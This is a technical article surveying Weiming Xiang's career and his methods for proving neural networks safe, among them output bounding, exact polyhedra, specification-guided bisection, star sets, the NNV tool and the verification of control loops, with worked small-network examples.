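# Weiming Xiang's work on reachability analysis and safety verification of neural networks

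## Xiang's career and the problem of proving a network safe

Weiming Xiang is a control theorist and computer scientist at Augusta University in Georgia. He works on ways to prove that a neural network, or a machine it controls, cannot do something its designers have ruled out. His methods compute a set that contains every output the network can produce from a given range of inputs, then check whether that set includes any forbidden outputs. Engineers usually gain confidence in a network by testing it on many individual inputs instead. The main application of Xiang's work is to cyber-physical systems, which are physical systems run by software, such as cars, drones and robot arms.

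Xiang trained in China. According to the biographical note in Xiang and Xiao (2014), *Stabilization of switched continuous-time systems with all modes unstable*, he earned a first degree in electrical engineering in 2005 and a master's in automation in 2007, then taught control theory as a lecturer in Mianyang. He received his doctorate from Southwest Jiaotong University in 2014. His thesis was on formal methods (mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification) for hybrid traffic systems, which mix continuous motion with sudden switches. His website lists later posts at the University of Hong Kong from May to October 2015, the University of Texas at Arlington until August 2016, and Vanderbilt University from September 2016 to July 2019. Augusta University then hired him as an assistant professor. He had over 50 papers by then, according to Jagwire's *New faculty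 to join the School of Computer and Cyber Sciences*, and the university's *Weiming Xiang* page now lists him as an associate professor.

### Switched systems and Lyapunov functions

Most of Xiang's early papers are about switched systems. A switched system has several modes, each with its own equations of motion, and a signal that sets which mode is active. The basic question is whether the state settles or grows without bound, which depends on both the modes and the timing of the switches.

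The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a quantity V that is positive everywhere except at the resting point and falls along every trajectory, much as friction drains the energy of a pendulum. Finding such a function proves that the system comes to rest, without the need to solve its equations. Switching complicates this because V may jump upwards when the mode changes. Suppose V decays at rate λ between switches and grows by a factor of at most μ at each switch. One stretch of length τ followed by one switch then multiplies V by at most μe^(−λτ), which is below 1 whenever τ > ln μ / λ. The system is therefore stable if the time between switches, called the "dwell time", is always long enough. *Reachable set estimation for switched linear systems with dwell-time switching* (2018), which Xiang co-wrote, starts from this pattern of steady decrease and bounded increase. Xiang and Xiao had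 earlier reversed the pattern for systems in which every mode is unstable. In those systems V may grow between switches and the switches have to reduce it, so the dwell time needs an upper limit as well as a lower one.

A Lyapunov function can also bound the states a system can reach. If V falls everywhere on the boundary of the region V(x) ≤ c, a state that starts inside never leaves. For a quadratic V the region is an ellipsoid, which contains every state the system can reach from inside it. *Reachable set estimation and control for switched linear systems with dwell-time restriction* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2016) uses Lyapunov functions to design a controller that keeps the state inside a prescribed set, and applies the method to a control network that loses data packets. *Output Reachable Set Estimation for Switched Linear Systems* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) encloses the outputs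 of switched systems in unions of ellipsoids and uses the result for safety verification. Hoang-Dung Tran and Taylor Johnson were also Xiang's co-authors on his first papers on reachability for neural networks.

The tool did not carry over. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks*, explained why. Earlier Lyapunov results for neural networks dealt with recurrent networks, which researchers model by differential equations. A feedforward network is a set of algebraic equations: numbers enter, pass once through fixed formulas and come out. Nothing evolves in time, so there is no trajectory along which V could fall. (Time comes back once the network controls a machine, which is a separate problem.)

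### What counts as a proof

Each layer of a feedforward network takes a list of numbers x, computes Wx + θ with fixed weights W and biases θ, and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The output of each layer is the input of the next, so the whole network is a single function F.

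A very small network is enough to show the ideas. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, and two hidden neurons:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- output y = h1 + h2

The requirement is that y stays below 1.6.

The input set X is the set of inputs for which the property must hold, here the unit square. The reachable set Y is the set of all outputs F(x) for x in X. The safety specification S is the condition the outputs must meet, here y < 1.6, and the unsafe region ¬S is the set of outputs that violate it. The network is safe exactly when Y and ¬S have no point in common.

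Y is easy to find by hand for this network. The two diagonals cut the square into four triangles, and the output follows one linear formula in each: 2x1 − 1 where both neurons are active, x1 − x2 where only h1 is, x1 + x2 − 1 where only h2 is, and 0 where neither is. Within their triangles, these formulas produce every value from 0 to 1 and no others, so Y = [0, 1] and the network is safe.

Larger networks rarely allow this, so Xiang and colleagues proposed computing an over-approximation, a set Ỹ that is easier to find and certain to contain Y. Their first lemma is that if Ỹ does not meet the unsafe region, neither does Y, because Y lies inside Ỹ. Suppose some method returns Ỹ = [0, 1.5] for the small network. This is enough to prove the network safe, even though no input produces an output of 1.5.

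The converse of the lemma does not hold, because a network can be safe even if Ỹ overlaps the unsafe region. For example, if a cruder method returns [0, 2], the estimate overlaps the unsafe region from 1.6 upwards. That overlap may contain real outputs, or it may exist only because the estimate is too large, and Ỹ alone is not enough to determine which. The result is therefore "uncertain", and the next step is a tighter computation or a search for an input that produces an unsafe output. Researchers call a method sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always determines whether the network is safe or unsafe. A single over-approximation is sound but not complete, because it can leave the question undecided.

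### Why not just test, or just compute the exact answer?

Testing can prove a network unsafe by finding a single bad output, but it can't prove a network safe. Xiang and colleagues ran 5,000 random simulations of a network that models a robot arm and found no unsafe output, but wrote that no finite number of simulations would be enough to prove the network safe.

Random tests can miss unsafe outputs because ReLU networks can have very narrow spikes. Suppose the small network gains the term 2·ReLU(1 − 1000|x1 − 0.3| − 1000|x2 − 0.6|), which a few more ReLU neurons can produce, since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The output now reaches 2 at the point (0.3, 0.6). It exceeds the limit of 1.6 only on a patch covering 8 parts in 100 million of the square, and 5,000 random tests have about one chance in 2,500 of landing there. This example is contrived, but training fixes a network's behaviour only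 at finitely many examples, and slight changes to an input can produce badly wrong outputs. Tests can support a proof only together with a limit on how much the output can change between test points, which Xiang's first algorithm was meant to supply.

Computing the exact answer by going through the cases one by one worked for four triangles, but it becomes impractical for larger networks because each extra neuron can double the number of cases. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) put the worst case at 2^n sub-problems for n ReLU neurons. They tested their solver on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons, so the worst case is 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, sub-problems. Their solver avoided most of the splitting in practice. They also argued that verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, which means, roughly,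 that a method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

Xiang's papers repeat that result, which is correct, although the original proof had gaps. The problem is to decide whether some input in X leads to a given kind of output, such as an unsafe one. A problem in NP needs a short piece of evidence for the answer "yes", and Katz and colleagues offered the input itself. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, objected that nobody had shown that such an input can always be written down briefly. They used the on-off pattern of the ReLU neurons instead, because fixing the pattern leaves a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. They also repaired the other half of the proof, where a component meant to force inputs to be 0 or 1 allowed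 other values.

Restricting the shape of the network hardly helps. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem stays hard with one layer and one output, and *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves that it remains NP-complete for networks only four neurons wide, provided they may be deep. These results assume exact real numbers, and *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) points out that the difficulty may differ for the rounded arithmetic that real devices use. Still, worst-case hardness is a good reason to accept over-approximation and some uncertain verdicts.

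### What a proof depends on

Even a correct safety proof holds only under its assumptions, including the set of inputs it considers. In the robot-arm example of Xiang and colleagues, the training data came from joint angles between 75 and 105 degrees, and the proof was meant to cover angles between 60 and 120. They assumed that physical limits or design rules would keep the arm within that wider range. If a joint reaches 130 degrees, the proof does not apply.

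Someone also has to choose the specification. In the same example, the tip of the arm has to stay inside a rectangle. But the network only predicts where the tip is, so the proof bounds the predictions. Whether the real tip stays inside the rectangle depends on the network's accuracy, which needs a separate argument.

In a control loop, the proof also depends on a model of the physical system. The network's output moves the car and the new position becomes the next input, so bounding the car's future positions requires equations for its motion. If the real brakes are weaker than the modelled ones, the car may crash even though the theorem about the model is true. Xiang's control work had handled a mild form of this problem. To verify switched systems with uncertain parameters, Xiang and colleagues showed that each stays within a set distance of a system with exact parameters, then verified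 the exact system. This method covers errors whose size is bounded in advance, but not effects missing from the model.

Rounding is a smaller problem. Many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but networks run with rounding, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A verdict very close to the limit can therefore depend on how a particular computer rounds.

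### The field as it looked in 2018

Xiang was the first of eight authors of *Verification for Machine Learning, Autonomy, and Neural Networks Survey* (Xiang, Musau and colleagues, 2018), a survey from October 2018. It covers autonomous cyber-physical systems with "learning enabled components", its term for parts whose behaviour comes from training, so its subject is wider than neural networks. It starts with self-driving cars and safety architectures, then covers neural-network controllers, methods that infer specifications or state machines from observed behaviour, and safe reinforcement learning, before reaching the verification and testing of networks. Much of it is a catalogue with one paragraph per paper, and the conclusion is a single sentence.

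Xiang and his co-authors called it "unrealistic" to think that anyone will ever verify every part of an autonomous system. They thought this would be far harder than proving every desirable behaviour of a processor with billions of transistors. Nobody is likely to write down all the specifications, and the computation needed to check them typically grows exponentially with the size of the system. They were more hopeful about monitoring systems while they run. In one design they describe, a reachability calculation that takes tens of milliseconds helps decide how long a complex controller may stay in charge.

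On networks alone, their tables show how uneven progress was:

| Tool | Approach | Neurons in the listed network | Longest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeVer | logic solver | 32 | about 6 minutes |
| Reluplex | logic solver | 2,400 (see below) | about 4.6 days |
| Sherlock | mixed-integer programming | 3,822 | about 3 days |
| AI² | over-approximation | 53,000 | up to 1 hour |

The times are only roughly comparable because the runs used different machines and different properties. The Reluplex figure of 2,400 also looks like a mistake, since Katz and colleagues give eight layers and 300 ReLU neurons per network, and 2,400 is the product of the two. Even so, the tool that over-approximates handled the largest network in this group.

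Networks inside control loops were harder to verify. Xiang and colleagues reported in 2018 that one logic-based approach could hardly solve even the smallest instances of the cart-pole problem, a textbook exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart. Verifiers have improved a good deal since, helped by a yearly competition that began in 2020, but Ladner and colleagues still describe neural network verification as "an open problem".

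The survey also describes the limits of Xiang's own methods. In his exact method for ReLU networks, the number of polyhedra (sets described by finitely many linear inequalities) can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. The simulation-based method from the robot-arm paper works with many more activation functions, but its error builds up from layer to layer, so deeper networks need more simulations.

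## Bounding the outputs of a single network, 2017 to 2018

In 2017 and 2018, Xiang, Tran and Johnson wrote three papers on bounding the outputs of a feedforward network, all with Xiang as first author. One method runs the network at the points of a grid and adds a margin of error around each result. Another computes the reachable set exactly, but only for ReLU networks. The third also uses a grid, but makes it fine only where the outputs come close to the unsafe region.

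The small network from the previous section can illustrate all of these methods. It computes h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) and y = h1 + h2, and the requirement is y < 1.6. Its reachable set is [0, 1], so any overestimate is easy to see.

### Maximum sensitivity

To bound how much the output can change between test points, Xiang and colleagues define a network's maximum sensitivity at an input, for a radius δ, as the largest change in any output when each component of that input can shift by up to δ. Earlier researchers had defined sensitivity as an average over many inputs. An average is useful for choosing weights or architectures, but it can hide the worst case, which matters for safety.

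The algorithm works through the network layer by layer. Each value entering a layer may differ from its central value by up to δ. If a neuron has weights w_j and its weighted sum at the centre is c, the sum can shift by at most r = δ·Σ|w_j|, so it lies between c − r and c + r. The method requires only that the activation function f never decreases, which is true of ReLU, tanh and the logistic function. The extreme values of f over that range are therefore at the two ends, so the neuron's output differs from f(c) by at most the larger of |f(c + r) − f(c)| and |f(c − r) − f(c)|. The largest such difference in the layer becomes δ for the next layer.

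To cover a whole input set, the algorithm divides it into square cells of radius δ (half the side). It runs the network at the centre of each cell and draws a box around the output, with the sensitivity as the box's radius. The union of these boxes contains the reachable set. The algorithm returns "unsafe" if the output at any centre is unsafe. Otherwise, it returns "safe" if the union doesn't overlap the unsafe region and "uncertain" if it does.

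For the small network, the whole square can be treated as a single cell with centre (0.5, 0.5) and radius 0.5. Both weighted sums are 0 at the centre and can change by up to 0.5 × (1 + 1) = 1. Each hidden neuron can therefore rise from 0 to 1, so the radius after the hidden layer is 1. The output adds the two neurons, which doubles the radius to 2. Since y = 0 at the centre, the estimate is [−2, 2] and the result is "uncertain".

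Four cells of radius 0.25 are enough for a proof. The radius is now 0.5 after the hidden layer and 1 at the output. The network gives y = 0 at the centres of the two left-hand cells and y = 0.5 at the centres of the two right-hand cells, so the estimates are [−1, 1] and [−0.5, 1.5]. Their union, [−1, 1.5], lies entirely below 1.6.

This estimate is still loose, since a sum of two ReLUs is never negative. It is loose partly because each box has to be symmetric around the simulated output, and partly because the algorithm gives every neuron in a layer the radius of the one that varies most. In the cell around (0.25, 0.25), for example, h2 is zero throughout, but the algorithm lets it vary by 0.5 because h1 does. For networks with several layers, the algorithm therefore computes only an upper bound on the maximum sensitivity. With a single cell, the true value is 1 and the algorithm returns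 2. The method remains sound because the error only makes the boxes larger.

Xiang and colleagues first tried the method on a network with two inputs, two outputs and five tanh neurons with random weights. The estimate became tighter as the cells shrank, at little cost:

| Cell radius | Simulations | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25 | 0.044 s |
| 0.05 | 100 | 0.053 s |
| 0.025 | 400 | 0.086 s |
| 0.0125 | 1,600 | 0.251 s |

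The robot-arm network has the same shape. At a radius of 0.05, the estimate extended beyond the permitted rectangle, so the result was "uncertain" even though all 5,000 tests had passed. At a radius of 0.02, the estimate fitted inside the rectangle and the proof succeeded.

Both examples have only two inputs, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A box with sides of length 1 in n dimensions needs ⌈1/(2δ)⌉^n cells. At a radius of 0.1, that is 25 cells for two inputs and 9,765,625 for ten. For an image of 20 by 20 pixels it is 5^400, a number with 280 digits. Halving the radius multiplies the count by 2^n. Using faster computers, or spreading the cells over many of them, would not help much against this growth.

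### Exact polyhedra for ReLU networks

For ReLU networks it is possible to do without a margin of error. Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2017), in *Reachable Set Computation and Safety Verification for Neural Networks with ReLU Activations*, use the fact that a ReLU layer is linear once we fix which neurons are on and which are off. Their input set is a polyhedron or a union of several, and each layer takes three steps:

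1. Apply the weights and biases to the polyhedron, which gives the set of weighted sums z.
2. For each on/off pattern, cut out the part of the set where the sums of the "on" neurons are at least 0 and those of the "off" neurons are at most 0.
3. Replace the coordinates of the "off" neurons with 0 and leave the others unchanged.

The last step multiplies z by a diagonal matrix P, which has a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. Each resulting piece is also a polyhedron, so the same steps work for the next layer. After the final layer, a linear program checks whether any piece overlaps the unsafe region. Because the pieces contain only outputs the network can produce, an overlap proves that the network is unsafe.

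In the small network, the first step turns the square of inputs into a diamond with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The axes cut the diamond into four triangles, one for each pattern. The triangle where both neurons are on stays as it is. Each triangle where only one neuron is on collapses onto a segment of that neuron's axis, from 0 to 1, and the triangle where both are off collapses to the point (0, 0). Adding the two coordinates gives values from 0 to 1 for the first triangle and both segments, and 0 for the point, so the result is exactly [0, 1].

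The preprint's formula for patterns with some neurons on and some off mistakenly leaves out the collapse, although the derivation just before it has the correct map. Taken literally, the formula would give [−1, 1] for the small network. For other input sets, it could miss outputs the network produces, which would make the method unsound.

A layer of n neurons has 2^n patterns, and in the worst case the number of polyhedra is multiplied by that amount at each layer. The paper's test network had three inputs, two outputs and seven hidden layers of seven neurons with random weights, so the limit was 2^49, or about 560 trillion polyhedra. The actual count grew only from 20 after the first layer to 1,250 at the end, because most patterns never occur. This is partly because seven planes can divide three-dimensional space into at most 64 regions, which makes at least half of the 128 patterns in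 the first layer impossible.

Even so, the computation took 1,238 seconds on a laptop-class processor, or 705 seconds on four cores in parallel, which is a long time for 49 hidden neurons. The algorithm as written checks every pattern for every polyhedron, including those that turn out to be empty. That means 128 checks per polyhedron for a layer of seven neurons, but about 10^15 for a layer of 50. Xiang and colleagues named reducing the number of polyhedra as the main task for later work.

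### Splitting only near the unsafe region

A uniform grid is equally fine everywhere, even where outputs are so far from the unsafe region that a rough bound would be enough. In *Specification-Guided Safety Verification for Feedforward Neural Networks*, Xiang, Tran and Johnson (2018) use the safety specification to choose where to refine the grid.

They also replaced the common radius with a separate interval for each neuron. The lower end of a weighted sum uses the lowest value of each input with a positive weight and the highest value of each input with a negative weight, and the upper end does the reverse. Applying the activation function to both ends gives the interval for the neuron's output. (The printed formulas stop at the weighted sum, but the text leading up to them includes the activation function, and the method needs it.)

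The algorithm starts with the whole input set as a single cell and computes its output box. If the box does not overlap the unsafe region, the algorithm discards the cell as safe. Otherwise it cuts the cell in half and repeats the check on each half. It returns "safe" when no cells remain, and "uncertain" if it reaches an undecided cell narrower than a chosen tolerance.

On the small network, each hidden neuron has a weighted sum between −1 and 1 and therefore an output between 0 and 1, so the first estimate is y ∈ [0, 2]. This is too high because interval arithmetic treats h1 and h2 as independent. In fact h1 reaches 1 only at the corner (1, 0) and h2 only at (1, 1), so they are never both 1. The estimate overlaps the unsafe region, and the algorithm has to split:

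| Cell | Estimate for y | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| whole square | [0, 2] | split x1 |
| x1 ≤ 0.5 | [0, 1] | none, safe |
| x1 ≥ 0.5 | [0, 2] | split x2 |
| x1 ≥ 0.5, x2 ≤ 0.5 | [0, 1.5] | none, safe |
| x1 ≥ 0.5, x2 ≥ 0.5 | [0, 1.5] | none, safe |

The proof ends with three cells. Splitting x2 first would have produced only two, since both halves give [0, 1.5]. The paper does not specify which side to cut, although the choice can matter a lot when there are many inputs.

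Xiang and colleagues also proved that the excess width of an output box is at most γ times the width of its cell, where γ is the product of the sizes (norms) of the weight matrices, multiplied by a constant for the steepness of the activation function in each layer. So if a network is safe with some room to spare, the algorithm can always prove it by using small enough cells. For the small network, γ is 4 and the room to spare is 0.6, so cells narrower than 0.15 are certain to work. A uniform grid of such cells would have 49 of them, while the algorithm needed only three. In deep networks, γ can become so large that the guarantee has little practical value.

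According to the paper, the method needs only "about 3%-7%" of the computation that maximum sensitivity needs. Both figures come from one run on one random network with two inputs and five hidden layers of ten neurons. Bisection used 4,095 intervals and took 21.45 seconds, while the uniform grid used 111,556 intervals and took 294.37 seconds. The range therefore reflects two measures of the same run, 3.67% of the intervals and 7.28% of the time, rather than variation between problems. The paper does not report whether a coarser uniform grid would also have been enough. The method also changed both the bounds and the splitting, so the saving is not due to bisection alone.

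For the robot arm, however, bisection proved safety with 15 cells in 0.27 seconds, while the uniform grid had needed 729 cells.

The last experiment used a network with 25 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits from 400-pixel images with about 97.5% accuracy. Xiang and colleagues let the nine pixels in the top left corner of an image change by up to 0.5 each, and proved for all 5,000 images that no such change would alter the classification. One of these proofs took 512 bisections, whereas a uniform grid of radius 0.1 over nine inputs would have almost two million cells. When they let a block of 16 pixels vary, they found a change that made the network classify a 2 as a 1. The nine-pixel test is less demanding than the size of the images suggests, since 391 of the 400 inputs stayed fixed.

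### How the methods compare

| | Maximum sensitivity | Exact polyhedra | Specification-guided bisection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation functions | any that never decrease | ReLU and linear | any that never decrease |
| Possible verdicts | safe, unsafe, uncertain | safe, unsafe | safe, uncertain |
| Complete? | no | yes | no |
| Cost grows mainly with | number of inputs | number of neurons | number of inputs, and closeness to the unsafe region |
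| Small network | [−1, 1.5] with four cells | [0, 1] | at most 1.5 with three cells |

All three methods are sound. The narrow spike from the previous section lifts the output to 2 at the point (0.3, 0.6), so any sound estimate for a cell containing that point has to include 2. None of the methods can therefore return "safe" for the altered network, however coarse the grid. The exact method would return "unsafe". Maximum sensitivity would do so only if the centre of a cell landed on the spike, and would otherwise return "uncertain". Bisection would keep dividing the cells around the spike until it reached the tolerance and then also return "uncertain", because it never simulates individual inputs. Adding one simulation per cell would improve bisection with little extra computation.

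Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, reviewed 18 verification methods and wrote their own version of each. They call the exact method ExactReach, and their account of it includes the collapse that the preprint's formula leaves out. They class it as complete but say it "does not scale". They call the maximum sensitivity method MaxSens and class it as incomplete. Its running time scales well with the number of layers and poorly with the number of inputs, but they warn that its error builds up quickly with depth. They mention specification-guided bisection as a remedy for the wasteful grid but don't test it separately.

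Liu and colleagues also show that MaxSens gives tighter results if its boxes do not have to be centred on the simulated output. For the small network with one cell, this change narrows the bounds from [−2, 2] to [0, 2]. The bounds are then the same as those of ordinary interval arithmetic, which the bisection method also uses.

Their experiments show that such crude bounds are still attractive because they are fast to compute. On a digit-reading network with ten hidden layers of 20 neurons, a method that tightens the bounds by linear programming took about 300,000 times as long as interval arithmetic. Another method tracks how neurons depend on the inputs, which avoids some of the error that produced [0, 2] above. It took about 1,400 times as long as interval arithmetic on that network, but only 11 times as long on a random network with far fewer inputs. Liu and colleagues computed the exact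 reference bounds for these tests by mixed-integer programming, because their version of ExactReach "quickly becomes intractable as the number of nodes increases". Some of that slowness may come from their code, which they wrote to be readable rather than fast, but the growth in the number of polyhedra is part of the method.

Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, write that early methods for networks in control loops "frequently suffered from significant over-approximation errors", and attribute much of the error to box-shaped sets. Their examples include two papers that Xiang co-wrote in 2018. Neither is among the three discussed here, but maximum sensitivity and bisection use the same kind of box. Many small boxes can approximate a single network's curved or bent output set closely enough for a proof, but in a control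 loop the excess from each step enters the calculation for the next, so the errors compound.

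## Star sets, the NNV tool and networks in control loops, from 2018

Computing with the exact polyhedra of 2017 was slow. Boxes were faster but discarded information about how neurons depend on one another. In 2019 Hoang-Dung Tran, Xiang and five colleagues published a method based on star sets, which keep most of that information and take less computation than polyhedra. Researchers had already used star sets to verify large linear systems.

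Tran is the first author of the star-set papers and of the paper on NNV, the tool that implements star sets. Xiang is sixth of seven authors on the 2019 star-set paper, sixth of eight on the NNV paper and third of four on a paper about image networks. The order of names doesn't show how much of the work Xiang did. He is the first author of two papers from the same period on systems that evolve over time.

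### How a star set works

A star set has a centre c, basis vectors v1, …, vm and a list of linear constraints on the weights α1, …, αm. It contains every point

c + α1v1 + … + αmvm

whose weights satisfy the constraints. For the small network of the previous sections, the input set is the unit square. As a star, it has centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraints that α1 and α2 lie between 0 and 1. The weights are then simply the inputs x1 and x2.

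A linear layer with weights W and biases θ moves a star's centre c to Wc + θ, turns each basis vector v into Wv and leaves the constraints unchanged. In the small network, the weighted sums x1 − x2 and x1 + x2 − 1 form a star with centre (0, −1) and basis vectors (1, 1) and (−1, 1). The transformation takes one matrix multiplication, however many constraints there are. Polyhedra are harder to transform. Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, attribute the slowness of the polyhedral method to these transformations and to repeated conversion between a polyhedron's inequalities and its corners. Splitting a star in two also takes little computation, because it only adds a constraint on the weights of the basis vectors.

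### The ReLU step, exact and approximate

The exact method handles one neuron at a time. Tran, Musau and colleagues had developed this procedure for polyhedra in *Parallelizable Reachability Analysis Algorithms for Feed-Forward Neural Networks*. It first finds the range of each neuron's weighted sum. If the sum is never negative, the neuron leaves it unchanged. If the sum is never positive, the neuron sets it to zero. The method splits the set only when the sum can have either sign, which avoids many of the pattern checks in Xiang's 2017 algorithm.

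With stars, the "on" half gains the constraint that the sum is at least 0. The "off" half gains the opposite constraint, and the neuron's coordinate becomes 0 in the centre and in every basis vector. In the small network, the first neuron splits the star along α1 = α2, and the second splits both halves along α1 + α2 = 1. The four resulting stars correspond to the four triangles found by hand earlier and together give the exact output range [0, 1].

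Because the weights still correspond to the original inputs, the exact method can also identify every unsafe input. Suppose the limit on y were 0.8 instead of 1.6. Where both neurons are on, y = 2α1 − 1, so the unsafe inputs in that piece are exactly those with x1 ≥ 0.9.

The number of stars can still grow exponentially, so there is also an approximate method that never splits. It replaces the output of an undecided neuron with a new weight β, and confines β to a triangle around the graph of the ReLU function. If the weighted sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the constraints are:

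- β ≥ 0
- β ≥ z
- β ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Both sums in the small network range from −1 to 1, so the third constraint becomes β ≤ (z + 1)/2. For the two neurons, this means

β1 ≤ (α1 − α2 + 1)/2 and β2 ≤ (α1 + α2)/2.

Adding them cancels α2 and leaves y ≤ α1 + 1/2, which is at most 1.5, so a single pass gives [0, 1.5] and proves the network safe. Interval arithmetic, which ignores the shared inputs, gave [0, 2]. The remaining excess comes from the triangles. At the input (1, 0.5) both sums are 0.5, but the triangles allow each neuron to output up to 0.75.

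### Results on ACAS Xu

In the NNV paper, Tran and colleagues tested these methods on the 45 ACAS Xu networks. They used standard properties 3 and 4, which roughly require that a network not output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and the gap is closing. For each property, 42 networks are safe and three are not. The times below are totals for all 45 networks on four processor cores.

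| Method | Property 3: settled | Time | Property 4: settled | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact star | 45 | 1,371 s | 45 | 470 s |
| Approximate star | 29 | 52 s | 32 | 19 s |
| Zonotopes | 2 | 3 s | 1 | 5 s |
| Abstract domain | 19 | 72 s | 0 | 7 s |
| Reluplex | 45 | 28,454 s | 45 | 11,880 s |
| Marabou | 45 | 19,466 s | 45 | 8,470 s |
| ReluVal | 45 | 416 s | 45 | 27 s |

A zonotope is a star whose weights vary independently within fixed ranges, so it cannot represent the triangle constraints. The abstract-domain method bounds each neuron's output between two linear functions. Marabou succeeded Reluplex, and ReluVal combines interval methods with input bisection.

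The polyhedral method timed out on most of the networks, so switching to stars made a large difference. The exact star method was 21 times as fast as Reluplex on property 3 and 25 times as fast on property 4. Tran and colleagues emphasise these comparisons, but their table shows that ReluVal settled every case about three times as fast as exact stars on property 3 and 17 times as fast on property 4. The approximate method was faster still, but left about a third of the networks undecided.

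Splitting slows the exact method much more on some networks than on others. For property 3, the method finished one network in 1.8 seconds with 88 output sets, while another took 398 seconds and 70,631 sets. On three networks, the abstract domain proved property 3 and the approximate star did not, which is an exception to the claim that stars are tighter than the abstract domain.

### ImageStars

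In *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), Tran, Bak and colleagues extended the method to image classification networks. In an ImageStar, the centre and the basis vectors are images. For example, if an attacker can change one pixel by up to 2, the centre is the original image, the only basis image is 1 at that pixel and 0 elsewhere, and its weight lies between −2 and 2. Convolution is linear, so the network's filters can act on the centre and the basis images separately.

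Max pooling, which keeps only the brightest pixel of each small block, is not linear. In one of their examples, a block contains a pixel of value 4 + α and another of value 3. The first is brighter only when α is above −1, so the exact method splits the set at α = −1. The approximate method adds a new weight that is at least as large as both pixels and at most 6, the highest value either can reach. This is looser than the ReLU triangle, since the upper limit stays at 6 even when α = −2 and the true maximum is 3.

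Finding exact pixel ranges would also be slow. Tran and colleagues estimate that one layer of 224 × 224 × 32 values would take about 10 hours, even at a hundredth of a second per linear program. So they first compute rough ranges from the limits on the weights, which rules out most pixels, and solve linear programs only for the rest. This let them verify VGG16 and VGG19, image classifiers with more than 100 million parameters each, but only on small input sets that came from particular attacks on particular images.

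### The NNV tool

NNV is a free toolbox written in MATLAB, which many control engineers use. One part builds a model of the network, or of the network and the machine it controls, and computes reachable sets. The other part plots these sets, checks them against the safety specification and, if the result is uncertain, runs simulations to look for an unsafe case.

The 2020 version of NNV supports polyhedra, stars, ImageStars, zonotopes and the abstract domain. It can analyse feedforward and convolutional networks exactly if their activation functions are piecewise linear, such as ReLU, and approximately if they use sigmoid or tanh. For control systems, exact analysis also requires a linear, discrete-time model of the machine. NNV analyses nonlinear machines approximately, using CORA, a reachability tool from Munich, for part of the computation.

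### Verifying a control loop

Engineers call the machine under control the "plant". A neural network controller reads the plant's state at regular intervals and holds its command constant until the next reading. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, verify such a system as follows:

1. Start with the set of states the plant may be in at the current reading.
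2. Compute a set that contains every command the network could give for those states.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant could pass through before the next reading, under any of those commands.
4. Take the states possible at the next reading as the new starting set, and repeat until the end of the chosen period.

If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe region, the system is safe for that period. The proof does not extend beyond it.

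Overestimates can compound quickly from step to step. Suppose a controller gives the command u = −x/2 and the plant moves from x to x + u, so every step halves the distance to zero. If x starts between −1 and 1, then u lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A method that stores these ranges as two separate boxes has to allow x = 1 together with u = 0.5, although the controller's command at x = 1 is −0.5. Its estimate for the next state is therefore [−1.5, 1.5]. After ten steps the estimate reaches about ±58, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

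A star avoids this because both quantities share a weight. With x = α and u = −α/2, their sum is correctly α/2. Tran and colleagues say this is why stars prevent the "explosion of conservativeness" they had seen with polyhedra in control loops. The advantage is smaller in NNV's approximate mode, which encloses all the stars in one box after each step. This keeps the number of sets from growing but discards the relationships between state variables. Xiang's algorithm passes the states and commands to the plant analysis as two separate sets, so it also loses the connection between them.

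### Xiang's work on systems over time

In *Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Neural Network Models* (2018), Xiang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues studied a magnet floating above an electromagnet. Their network was a model of the plant rather than a controller. It had eight tanh neurons and predicted the magnet's next position from its last position and the coil current. They traced the motion by feeding each prediction back into the network, and bounded each step with the same interval method as before.

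Xiang and colleagues divided the ranges of position and current into either 5 or 20 parts each and followed the system for about 50 steps. Both estimates contained all 200 random simulations, but the lower bound on the position stayed near 0.7 with 20 parts and kept falling towards 0.6 with 5. The finer division took 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.05 for the coarser one. They did not check a safety requirement, so the experiment shows how error builds up but not whether the magnet system is safe.

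In the 2020 paper, Xiang and colleagues looked for a way to get tight bounds with less computation. Bisection guided by the safety specification, described in the previous section, requires an unsafe region. A controller's command usually has no unsafe region of its own, because safety depends on where the plant goes. They therefore used simulations to guide the bisection. They ran the network on a sample of inputs and drew a box around the outputs. They then bisected the input set, but stopped dividing any cell whose estimated outputs lay inside the box, since that cell could not widen the overall range.

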